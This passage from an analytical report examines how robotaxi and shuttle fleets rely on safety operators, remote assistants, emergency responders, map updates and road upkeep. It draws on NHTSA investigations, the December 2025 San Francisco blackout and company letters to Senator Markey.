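Recent crashes at Avride, whose robotaxis Uber has offered in Texas since December 2025, show that the problem has continued since the Tempe crash. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 200 vehicles and 16 crashes, one of which involved a minor injury. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. In a statement quoted in *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, the company said that a trained safety operator was on board every time, that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the events. KERA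 News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) reports that only one crash report mentioned an operator trying to intervene.

These crashes do not show how often Avride's operators succeed, because the list excludes crashes they prevented. Some operators may also have tried to intervene without the report recording it. Still, the trained operators on board did not prevent these crashes, even though low speed should have made the errors easier to correct.

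Avride's later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), puts the number of incidents at 21. It also describes a fault that is especially hard to supervise, in which the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". When the software assigns high confidence to a wrong lane change, nothing prompts it to request a takeover, so the operator has to spot the error from the car's movement, when the car may already be crossing the line.

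## Can one person help many vehicles from a distance?

A safety operator on board watches one vehicle for a whole shift, but a remote assistant responds only when a vehicle requests help. One assistant can therefore cover dozens of vehicles, as long as few need help at once, and is spared hours of passive watching. However, the assistant has not seen the vehicle approach the scene and usually has only seconds to make sense of it.

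### Answering, suggesting and driving

Remote staff can answer a query from a vehicle, propose a path for it, or drive it. These three services have very different connection requirements.

| Service | Who drives | Tolerable delay | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | The automated driving system (ADS) | Several seconds, or longer if the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe | The ADS waits, decides alone or pulls over |
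| Proposing a path | The ADS, which checks the path and can refuse it | Several seconds, if the ADS checks the scene again before it moves | The ADS stays put or finds a safe place to stop |
| Remote driving | The distant person | A fraction of a second, and less at higher speeds | The vehicle has to stop at once by itself |

The delays in the table are rough judgements, because no federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

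In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven American companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026) replied that its specialists can only advise its trucks, and that a truck should still be able to pull safely off the freeway if it gets no answer. Motional, a robotaxi company, described a car that stops, sends its own plan to an assistant and waits for approval. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. In an example from Waymo's reply, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path.

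Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff may drive a car remotely. Tesla's reply, dated 26 March, describes this as a last resort. The car must be at or below 2 mph when the operator takes over, and cannot then go faster than 10 mph. Tesla checks the connection quality first, but did not explain what the car does if the connection then fails. If a car travelling at 10 mph began braking at a moderate 3 m/s² half a second after the failure, it would stop within 6 m, so the speed limit keeps that risk fairly small.

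Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### How much does the delay matter?

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the driver's commands reach the car late. Suppose the connection takes 250 milliseconds (ms) each way and the driver needs one second to react. At 40 mph, the car then travels 27 m before the brakes respond, compared with 18 m if an equally quick driver were on board. At 10 mph, the distances are 6.7 m and 4.5 m. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

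Companies gave Markey's office typical one-way delays ranging from about 100 ms at May Mobility, which runs small driverless fleets, to 300 ms for data travelling from Motional's cars to its staff. Waymo reported a median of 150 ms for its American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Markey's office argues that Waymo's own numbers undermine its claim that physical distance matters little, and the office is partly right. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so it needs at least 55 ms to cover the 11,000 km from San Francisco to Manila, more than half of the extra 100 ms of delay. But Waymo also told Markey that getting an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so an extra tenth of a second adds little. For remote assistance, it would be more useful to know how long the slowest few per cent of answers take on a bad day.

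### What Waymo and Tesla told officials

Waymo told Markey on 17 February that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Keeping 70 people on shift around the clock takes nearly 300 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

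The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. The Event Response Team, a senior group based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. Assistants in the Philippines must hold a local driving licence, speak good English, pass drug tests and learn American road rules.

Tesla emphasised that its own staff work in the United States. In a February filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Tesla, 2026), it argued that domestic operators know local driving customs better and have better connections. In its letter to Markey, Tesla said that its operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, and that the Palo Alto group backs up the Austin service. The operators can change a car's path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems and talk to passengers.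 Tesla did not disclose how many operators it has.

The letter presents remote help as unnecessary for safe driving. That is hard to reconcile with the filing, which cites reliability for "safety-critical interventions" as a reason to keep operators in the country. If safety depends on an operator's intervention, the system falls short of Level 4.

The filing also states that California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires all remote operators to hold US licences. Waymo's Philippine assistants need only local licences, so the rule probably does not cover people who only give advice.

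If Waymo kept its February ratio of assistants to vehicles, it would need about 470 assistants on duty for the 20,000 vehicles it plans to have by the end of 2027. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. To need only 70 assistants, it would have to cut requests per vehicle to roughly a seventh of the February rate.

### Why average demand is a poor guide

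Companies do not publish their request rates, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour and each answer takes one minute. Then 3,000 / 60 = 50 requests arrive each minute and keep 50 assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent of each other, the number in progress typically varies by about √50, or 7. A staff of 70 therefore has a comfortable margin, and standard queueing formulas suggest that only about one request in 200 would have to wait.

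If the request rate doubles, 100 requests arrive each minute. The 70 assistants answer 70 of them, and the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 vehicles are waiting.

The queue eventually levels off because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. If each moving vehicle asks for help every 30 minutes, this happens when 2,100 vehicles are still moving, since together they send 70 requests a minute, as many as the stewards can handle. The other 900, almost a third of the fleet, are stopped for about 13 minutes at a time, causing widespread blockages. With half as many requests, there was almost no waiting.

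Waymo matches each request with someone certified for it, so there is less spare capacity than if all 70 people could take any request. If they worked as two separate groups of 35, each with half the requests, about one request in 25 would have to wait on an ordinary day.

A company can also limit demand. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. These measures work only if they start before a queue forms.

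### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

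The timeline below combines Waymo's account to the utilities commission (Waymo, 2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
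| About 5 p.m. | Requests to assistants rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides, and city staff call again about the same car |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak |

The requests arrived together because one event left many cars facing dark signals, and all of them ran software that tended to ask for confirmation. A rough calculation shows that the timing mattered more than the total. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, spread evenly over six hours, the checks would have occupied about 20 assistants. With the 50 already busy in the earlier example, a staff of 70 could just have handled them. If half the crossings had fallen within one hour, those checks alone would have needed 58 assistants. With only 20 free, the queue would have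 grown by 38 requests a minute.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car as a separate case.

Waymo initially withheld the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, leaving up to 64 that someone had to end in person. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and some cars parked out of the way.

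These figures do not show how long streets were blocked, but individual cases in the city's records suggest that some blockages were long. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stuck Waymo held up one public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It regards this as an undercount, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The city cannot see how long all the stops lasted, because Waymo treats its regular reports to the commission as confidential.

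Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., but firefighters had to move one at 2:20 p.m.

Tesla told the commission that its cars completed every ride that day without interruption. Those cars had human drivers, so their record is little evidence of how a driverless Tesla fleet would have performed. The state's stoppage data would not show this either. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that Tesla does not have to report stoppages in California, because its service there does not count as autonomous.

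Waymo has since added an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that managers can act sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of checks. This should work better than hiring enough staff for an average day, because it removes the shared cause of the requests. But it also means the cars cross more dark junctions without a human check.

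It doesn't solve the problem of junctions where police direct traffic by hand, as they did during the blackout. Cars shouldn't treat such a junction as a four-way stop, and Waymo was still recalling its cars over manually controlled junctions in November 2026. San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks also led to traffic disruption involving Waymo cars, according to CBS News, though the shared cause there was large crowds rather than a power cut.

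### Who goes to the car?

Some problems need a person on the spot. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo has its own roadside team, uses local towing companies, and works with the delivery company DoorDash to send gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open. An open door keeps a car from leaving, and a remote assistant cannot close it. During the blackout, the roadside team moved dozens of vehicles, according to Blasting News' *Waymo, robotaxi in panne* (2026). Waymo has not disclosed the team's size.

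If the team is not close by, whoever is already there often does the work. In August 2025 a Waymo car got stuck on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, where a fire had slowed traffic. Remote assistance could not get it moving. About half an hour after the call for help, a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park, where a Waymo worker took over. Blasting News counts at least six cases in which police or firefighters moved a car.

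San Francisco's firefighters take up to three steps to move a stuck car, and each one takes somebody away from the emergency. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive the car away.

The hotline that emergency services use to reach the company can also become a bottleneck. During the blackout, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times while handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls to Waymo, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked her to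 get the cars off the road. Waymo had been warned that its hotline could fail six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, objected that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo replied that emergency services had asked for a way to move its vehicles, and that it did not want this to become the normal solution, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Both positions are reasonable, because firefighters need to be able to move a car that is in their way, but this doesn't oblige the city to provide the labour. Tesla says it allows remote driving at up to 10 mph so that an operator can move a badly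 placed car without waiting for police or a field crew. That would help with a single stuck car, but in a blackout each operator could drive only one at a time.

Passengers add to the burden, since a robotaxi has no driver to turn round and wake someone who has fallen asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep in one and woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking whether he was all right.

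Lawmakers have begun to respond. Texas now requires emergency response plans as well as state authorization, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A bill introduced in Congress in July would require operators to stay in contact with the authorities around the clock and keep their cars from obstructing rescuers, according to Darth Sahara's *После сбоев Waymo США хотят ввести единые правила для роботакси* (2026). San Francisco wants California to go further and make companies test their emergency plans in joint exercises, with requirements that increase with fleet size. Exercises seem especially useful because a hotline that works on a normal day can still leave a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes during a blackout.

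### When the advice is wrong

Remote staff can be useful after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called 911, according to the NTSB, and later directed the car to the kerb, after the child had stood up and walked to the side of the road. A person looking at the scene could judge whether it was safe to move the car, which the Cruise car's software had failed to do in San Francisco in 2023.

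The clearest official evidence of wrong advice comes from Austin, where the answer "No" led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus that same month. The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this.

The assurance is more convincing when an assistant proposes a path than when one answers a question. If the proposed path runs through a cyclist, the vehicle's sensors can detect the cyclist and its software can reject the path. But a vehicle requests help with a question because its software cannot determine the answer confidently, so it has little to check the reply against. Answering yes or no may therefore have the weakest protection against human error of the three services, even though it seems the most modest.

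The wording of the car's question may also have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?", as the NTSB quotes it, combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its lights were off. Asking the two questions separately, or requiring a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, would take a few more seconds and some staff time.

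Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part. The assistant worked in Michigan, and Waymo's connections are faster at its American centres, so the case is weak evidence against overseas staff in particular. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report could take up to two years, so the reason for the assistant's answer may not be public until early 2028.

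Nobody outside the companies knows how common such errors are. Markey asked each company to list every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

### Does remote help mean that a car is not autonomous?

Some critics treat the remote staff as hidden drivers. The Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) asked the transport secretary to investigate Waymo's "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines. Waymo answers, in *Advice not control* (2026) and in its letter to Markey, that assistants supply information while the ADS does all the driving.

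The staffing figures support Waymo on the narrow question of who is driving. Its cars covered about 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour. At an average of 20 mph, about 1,200 cars would be moving at any moment, too many for 70 people to steer. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 4 vehicle may receive remote assistance as long as it can reach a minimal risk condition without that help.

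Markey's office argues more convincingly that vehicles that often need guidance still depend heavily on people, whether a person or the software steers. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, and Waymo's staffing gives only a loose upper limit. If 70 assistants were always busy with one-minute requests, they could answer about 700,000 a week, or nearly two for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. If each request took 15 seconds, the limit would be about seven per trip.

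Waymo says the raw number of requests would be misleading because its software resolves the vast majority before an assistant replies. That is a fair reason not to judge the system by requests alone, but Waymo could instead publish how often a car waits for an answer and how often the answer changes what the car does. Motional released one figure of this kind, reporting that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The kind of help its cars need has changed, but the total amount could have risen or fallen.

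Philip Koopman's published criticism of Waymo's school-bus record is about how safely the cars behave, not whether they should be called "autonomous". Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, takes a similarly practical view in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that the San Francisco blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation.

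The blackout also showed what can happen when human help comes late. Most of the cars eventually drove on by themselves, and neither Waymo's account nor the city's describes a collision. But many waited in the road while help was delayed, including one in front of an ambulance.

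## Can better maps, software and road upkeep take over the steward's work?

A steward often steps in because the map or the software does not match the street. An operator can reduce these mismatches by updating the map sooner, relying on it less, improving the software's ability to detect situations it cannot interpret, or changing the street. Each change removes some of the steward's work, but most create work for somebody else.

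### How a fleet corrects its map

Streets change often enough to affect a single bus route. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) divides several cities into squares 30 m across and estimates how many had a change of lane layout or crosswalk within five months. The figure ranges from 0.7 to 6.8 squares per 1,000 depending on the city, not counting other changes such as hedge growth. A 10 km route crosses at least 333 squares, so it would have about two lane or crosswalk changes in five months in the fastest-changing city, and about one in 21 months in the slowest.

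Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, describe an update procedure for traffic signs, developed with the carmaker Renault:

1. Each car detects signs with its camera, averages each sign's position over successive frames, and compares the result with its stored map.
2. If the two disagree, the car reports it. The server then sends a "job request" to every car that enters that part of the map, and those cars upload what they detect.
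3. The server groups the detections by type of sign and then by location, so that two different signs on one pole stay separate.
4. It adds, moves or deletes signs and calculates the quality of the new map.
5. Once the quality is high enough, all cars receive the new map and the request ends. Until then, the server keeps collecting.

The team simulated this on 1.2 km of real urban road with 33 signs. An accuracy score that counts both missed and invented signs rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. Adding cars beyond about 30 improved only the estimates of the signs' positions. In a separate comparison, 50 cars found 29 of the 33 signs and added two that did not exist. The team could measure quality against the signs' true positions. The operator of a real fleet has no such reference and must judge quality by how well the cars agree, or send somebody to check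 the signs.

Thirty passes were enough because the simulated cameras missed only about 10% of signs. Real changes can be much harder to detect. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a camera-based system on streets where a crosswalk had appeared or disappeared. In a single pass, the system caught 48.9% of the real changes and raised false alarms in 34% of unchanged scenes. An earlier method had caught only 40.0% of the changes, but random guessing would have caught half.

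False alarms are the larger problem because most places have not changed. If seven places in 1,000 have changed, one pass would correctly flag about three and wrongly flag about 338. Repeated passes help, as the table shows for a system with these error rates. The table assumes that errors are independent from pass to pass and that the operator requires a sensible number of alarms before accepting a change.

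| Passes over each place | Real changes missed | Unchanged places flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 34% |
| 30 | about 21% | about 19% |
| 100 | about 7% | about 6% |
| 300 | under 1% | under 1% |

A large robotaxi fleet might collect 300 passes at a busy junction in a day or two, while a shuttle that makes 20 trips a day would need 15 days. Errors from different passes are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a van parked in the same place every morning hides the same crosswalk each time. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes false changes in single-pass detection to this kind of bias in what one vehicle can observe.

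### Who approves the change?

In 2020 Waymo's cars already uploaded the road changes they detected and shared them with the rest of the fleet, and its mapping team checked only some of them. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Amap, a Chinese mapping service owned by Alibaba, uses for three editing tasks: connecting the roads within a junction, finding where lanes merge or split, and marking which side of a lane line is drivable. People used to check every output, but now check 7%, 6% and 3% for the three tasks respectively. Amap estimates that this cuts the yearly cost of manual work from 41 million yuan to 1.94 million. It now updates the map hourly instead of weekly.

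Amap still pays people to inspect random samples, about 200 outputs a week for each task and 500 a month. In the latest two months, 98.36% of the sampled junctions were entirely correct. If that rate held for all 2.31 million junctions on the map, nearly 38,000 would contain an error. The published quality score for merging lanes covers only the merges the software reports, so it would not reveal any the software misses. In an earlier test on cities it had not trained on, the software missed more than 4% of merges.

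This software edits lines and labels. A shuttle that matches lidar scans to its map also depends on the point cloud, which is usually the only layer that contains a hedge. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating point clouds, describes support for such updates as very limited. The software must both detect a change and replace the old shape with an accurate new one. Bot Auto avoids the problem by rebuilding its truck maps daily from fresh trips, which is practical because its trucks keep using the same few highways.

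No matter how quickly maps are updated, the first vehicle to reach a changed street has only the old map. It must notice the change and respond safely, either by itself or with help from a steward.

### Driving with less map

A vehicle can map the road layout as it drives, which is called online mapping. A neural network projects images from cameras around the vehicle onto a flat grid seen from above, and outputs lane lines, kerbs and crosswalks as chains of points. The grid that Du and colleagues use reaches 36 m ahead. With firm braking and a half-second delay, a vehicle can stop within that distance from about 30 mph. Commercial systems probably cover more road, but a stored map has no such range limit and still shows the road ahead when a lorry blocks the cameras' view.

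Du and colleagues also tested how much a memory of earlier trips helps. They scored each method on how many map elements it placed within 0.5 to 1.5 m of their true position, with a penalty for invented ones. The best method without a stored map scored 39.9% on straight stretches and 28.0% on turns. Their own system scored 57.6% and 55.4% on its third pass over the same streets. The test used only 15 groups of clips and included artificial position errors, which lowered the scores of the methods without a stored map. Even so, the larger gain on turns suggests that memory helps most where the road is hardest to see.

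End-to-end driving goes further by replacing the hand-built chain of detection, prediction and planning with a single network, or a few trained together, that takes in camera images and outputs a path. Engineers train the system to imitate recorded driving and often refine it by rewarding good paths. Tesla and the British company Wayve take this approach, so they don't have to survey each city in advance or label every object in the training data by hand.

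The drawback is that it is hard to tell why the network chose a path. It might learn to stop at red lights by copying the car in front, and then fail when it is first in the queue. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that average scores can hide such shortcuts, and that published work mostly reports better benchmark results and offers few guarantees.

Many of the people who use end-to-end driving are in effect stewards themselves. *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber*, from the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy, reports that Tesla had 1.48 million subscriptions to its supervised driving system in the second quarter of 2026. It also mentions a deal for Wayve to supply supervised driving to the carmaker Stellantis. These cars can drive without a mapped route or a staffed control room, but the customer has to watch the road, and has the same trouble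 staying attentive as a paid safety operator, usually with much less training.

### Is driver assistance a "false summit"?

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it is fully autonomous a "false summit". Its main arguments are that cameras need lidar and radar as a backup, that a map stores what is already known so the computer can concentrate on what is new, and that a system that goes straight from pixels to steering is too opaque to trust alone. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety system to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It adds that a system matures only when it drives without a person, because human supervisors handle situations that would otherwise expose its weaknesses.

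The post does not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interprets it as criticism of the company. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo, because it has years of test data that newer rivals lack.

Waymo is right that when a supervisor takes over during testing, nobody learns what the car would have done next. Its claim that driver assistance cannot grow into full autonomy is weaker, because Tesla started from driver assistance and now runs some cars in Texas and Florida with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla may have closed the gap between driver assistance and full autonomy, or its service areas may have been fairly easy so far.

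Waymo's design also has limits. Its cars had lidar, maps and software checks, but during the year they still drove into floods and closed freeway lanes. A safety system can reject a path through a row of cones only if it recognizes that the cones close the lane. If it uses the same mistaken interpretation of the scene as the rest of the software, it will approve the path.

### How do end-to-end systems cope with rare events?

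Waymo has also published a test of rare scenes, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). To build it, software searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs and kept 6,888 miles. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original miles. The full dataset has 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, with scenes such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control, and people in uniform directing traffic.

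In the scored clips, trained raters gave three possible paths marks from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a safety or legal fault or a late reaction, and one for needless braking or poor progress. A model then plans its own path. If the plan stays close enough to a rated path, it earns that path's mark s. Otherwise the mark shrinks to

s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where r is the distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. At 25 mph or more, the allowance after three seconds is 1 m sideways. A plan that is 1.2 m to the side of a perfect path therefore gets 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 at that moment. The final mark combines the results at three and five seconds and cannot fall below 4.

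The best model that Xu and colleagues discuss scored 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May, and the smaller of its two models scored 7.251 on especially difficult scenes selected by people. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported 8.135 with a method that adjusts how much a model's written reasoning influences its path. The result is impressive because the model had been trained for a different vehicle with different cameras. But the average is hard to interpret. A model that scored 8 in every scene would have the same average as one that was perfect in two-thirds of the scenes and got the minimum of 4 in the rest, but the second model would need a steward far more often.

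The test also scores a plan without driving it, so other road users never respond to the car. These are research models, so their scores are weak evidence of how Tesla's or Wayve's software would perform.

Identifying a rare event does not ensure that cars can handle it either. Xu and colleagues listed flooded roads and closures for roadworks among the scenes they searched for in October 2025, and Waymo's cars failed at both in spring 2026.

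### Confident and wrong

Software could call for help more reliably if it knew when it was out of its depth. Its own confidence is a poor guide. A typical classifier gives each category it knows a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes the classifier knows, so it cannot answer "none of these". Suppose it knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and is shown a horse-drawn carriage. If the scores are 6, 2 and 1, it reports a car with a probability of 403 / (403 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 98%. That number means only that "car" fits much better than the other two options.

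Engineers can detect unfamiliar scenes by comparing the outputs of several separately trained networks, which tend to agree on familiar scenes and often differ on strange ones. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data and raises an alarm beyond a set distance. This works for a horse-drawn carriage but less well for a scene made of familiar parts, because a police officer directing traffic looks much like any other pedestrian and a closed lane looks like an empty one.

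A system can also estimate uncertainty for each thing it detects. When Du and colleagues gave every point on their live map its own margin of error, the score on the third pass rose from 50.7% to 57.6% on straight stretches and from 46.5% to 55.4% on turns. The software gives less weight to points that were hard to see. This addresses poor visibility, but the software can still assign a small margin to a clearly visible object of an unknown kind.

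Checking the operating limits is simpler, because a vehicle can measure rain, wind and light directly. But the check covers only conditions that somebody thought to list, which may be why Waymo's restrictions failed in the Atlanta flood.

A novelty alarm creates work for the control room, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of rare miles and goes off wrongly on 1% of ordinary ones. Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles each week in early 2026. If 0.03% of those miles were rare, the alarm would catch about 1,080 of them, miss 120 and go off wrongly 40,000 times a week. If each alarm took an assistant one minute, about four people on duty around the clock could answer them all. The 120 missed miles are the more serious problem, because no assistant would be alerted to them. Alarms that arrive together, as in the San Francisco blackout, would still overwhelm four people.

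### Can a language model take the assistant's place?

Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, might handle some of these questions. Waymo trains one with Google's Gemini to interpret scenes such as an officer's hand signals at a crash. The model gives the driving software "hints" about the scene, while faster software controls the car. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning.

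Amap's tests support the second point. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since superseded, got the connections right at 43% of junctions without examples and 52% with them, while Amap's specialized software got 98% right. But those tests required exact coordinates, and interpreting an officer's gesture needs much less precision. A vision-language model could already be useful for the questions a remote assistant answers about a stopped car, since a delay of a second or two would do little harm.

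The model's explanations also need checking, because *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that they can conceal the real cause of a decision. A car might report that it is stopping for an officer when it is actually following the car ahead. Three months after Waymo described its use of these models, it recalled its fleet, partly because of junctions under manual control, so the hints had evidently not solved that problem.

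### Changing the street

The simplest way to stop a hedge from confusing a vehicle is to cut it, and the Charlotte trial suggests that this works. A sensible schedule depends on the fastest growth, not the average. If a branch can grow 5 cm a week in a warm, wet spring and sways 15 cm in the wind, a crew that comes every eight weeks has to cut it back

8 × 5 + 15 = 55 cm

beyond the corridor that the vehicle needs clear. The vehicle could make this cheaper. Its lidar measures the gap to the branch on every trip, so the operator could send a crew when the gap gets small instead of on fixed dates.

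On a stretch of road with few features, an operator can also put up posts or panels for the lidar to match. They need to be solid, hard to move and unevenly spaced, because the vehicle could match the wrong post in an evenly spaced row. Somebody then has to report and replace any that a car knocks down.

Contractors usually know about a closure before any vehicle meets it, so they can report it early enough for a company to plan routes around it. The car must still recognize cones that are not where the plan showed them. According to NHTSA, after Waymo's cars entered planned roadworks in Phoenix, the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. The Bay Area incidents still followed a month later.

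Vehicles can also send information to the city. *Waymo Partners With Waze to Use Self-Driving Cars to Track Potholes* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Waymo and the navigation app Waze, both owned by Alphabet, announced a pilot on 9 April to send pothole data to local agencies. The city gets the inspection free but still has to pay a crew to fill the holes. A similar service for overgrown branches or faded lane markings would help automated vehicles more directly.

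### Signals that talk to vehicles

A connected traffic light broadcasts its current colour and the time until it changes by radio. A vehicle can use this to slow down early for a light that is about to turn red, or to receive the colour when a lorry hides the light. But at Cary, where the shuttle depended on such a link, junctions with lights were the leading cause of takeovers.

Suppose a route has four sets of lights and each link works 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four links work on

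0.99⁴ = 96%

of trips. A shuttle that makes 20 trips a day would meet a broken link on about 0.8 of them, or nearly one a day. If the link is its only way to read the lights, each failure needs a person. If cameras can read the lights as well, the link is a useful second source, and a failure matters only when the cameras also have trouble. A power cut defeats both at once, because it darkens the lights and, without a backup battery, switches off the radio.

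Deciding who pays is easiest on a campus, where one institution may own the road, the trees and the shuttle service. A robotaxi company's cars may use thousands of junctions and pass hedges that belong to hundreds of owners. A city has little reason to equip every junction for one company's cars, and the company has little reason to pay for equipment its rivals could use for free. Cameras that read ordinary traffic lights avoid this dispute, which probably helps explain why robotaxi companies rely on them.

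### One shuttle that combines the remedies

The WATonoBus, a shuttle at the University of Waterloo in Canada, combines several of these remedies. It drives a campus ring road at up to 20 km/h with six cameras, three lidars and two radars. An updated version of *WATonoBus* (Bhatt, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports almost two years of weekday service, including in rain, fog and heavy snow.

In snow, the shuttle searches for the kerb where its map places it, then relies on what the lidar finds there. If a snowbank has narrowed the road, the shuttle plans its path within the narrower space. It filters out individual snowflakes and raindrops, which made earlier shuttles stop. If lidar and radar detect something that the cameras cannot match to a known category, the software labels it an "unknown object", and the shuttle can still avoid it. In one example, the lidar software picks out geese near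 the kerb.

The shuttle also does some of the jobs the attendant had to do at Cary. It tracks who arrived first at an all-way stop, adjusts its path around obstacles, and searches up to 20 m ahead for a free place to pull over at a bus stop. The junctions Bhatt and colleagues describe have no traffic lights, so the design avoids the largest cause of takeovers at Cary and Charlotte but does not solve it.

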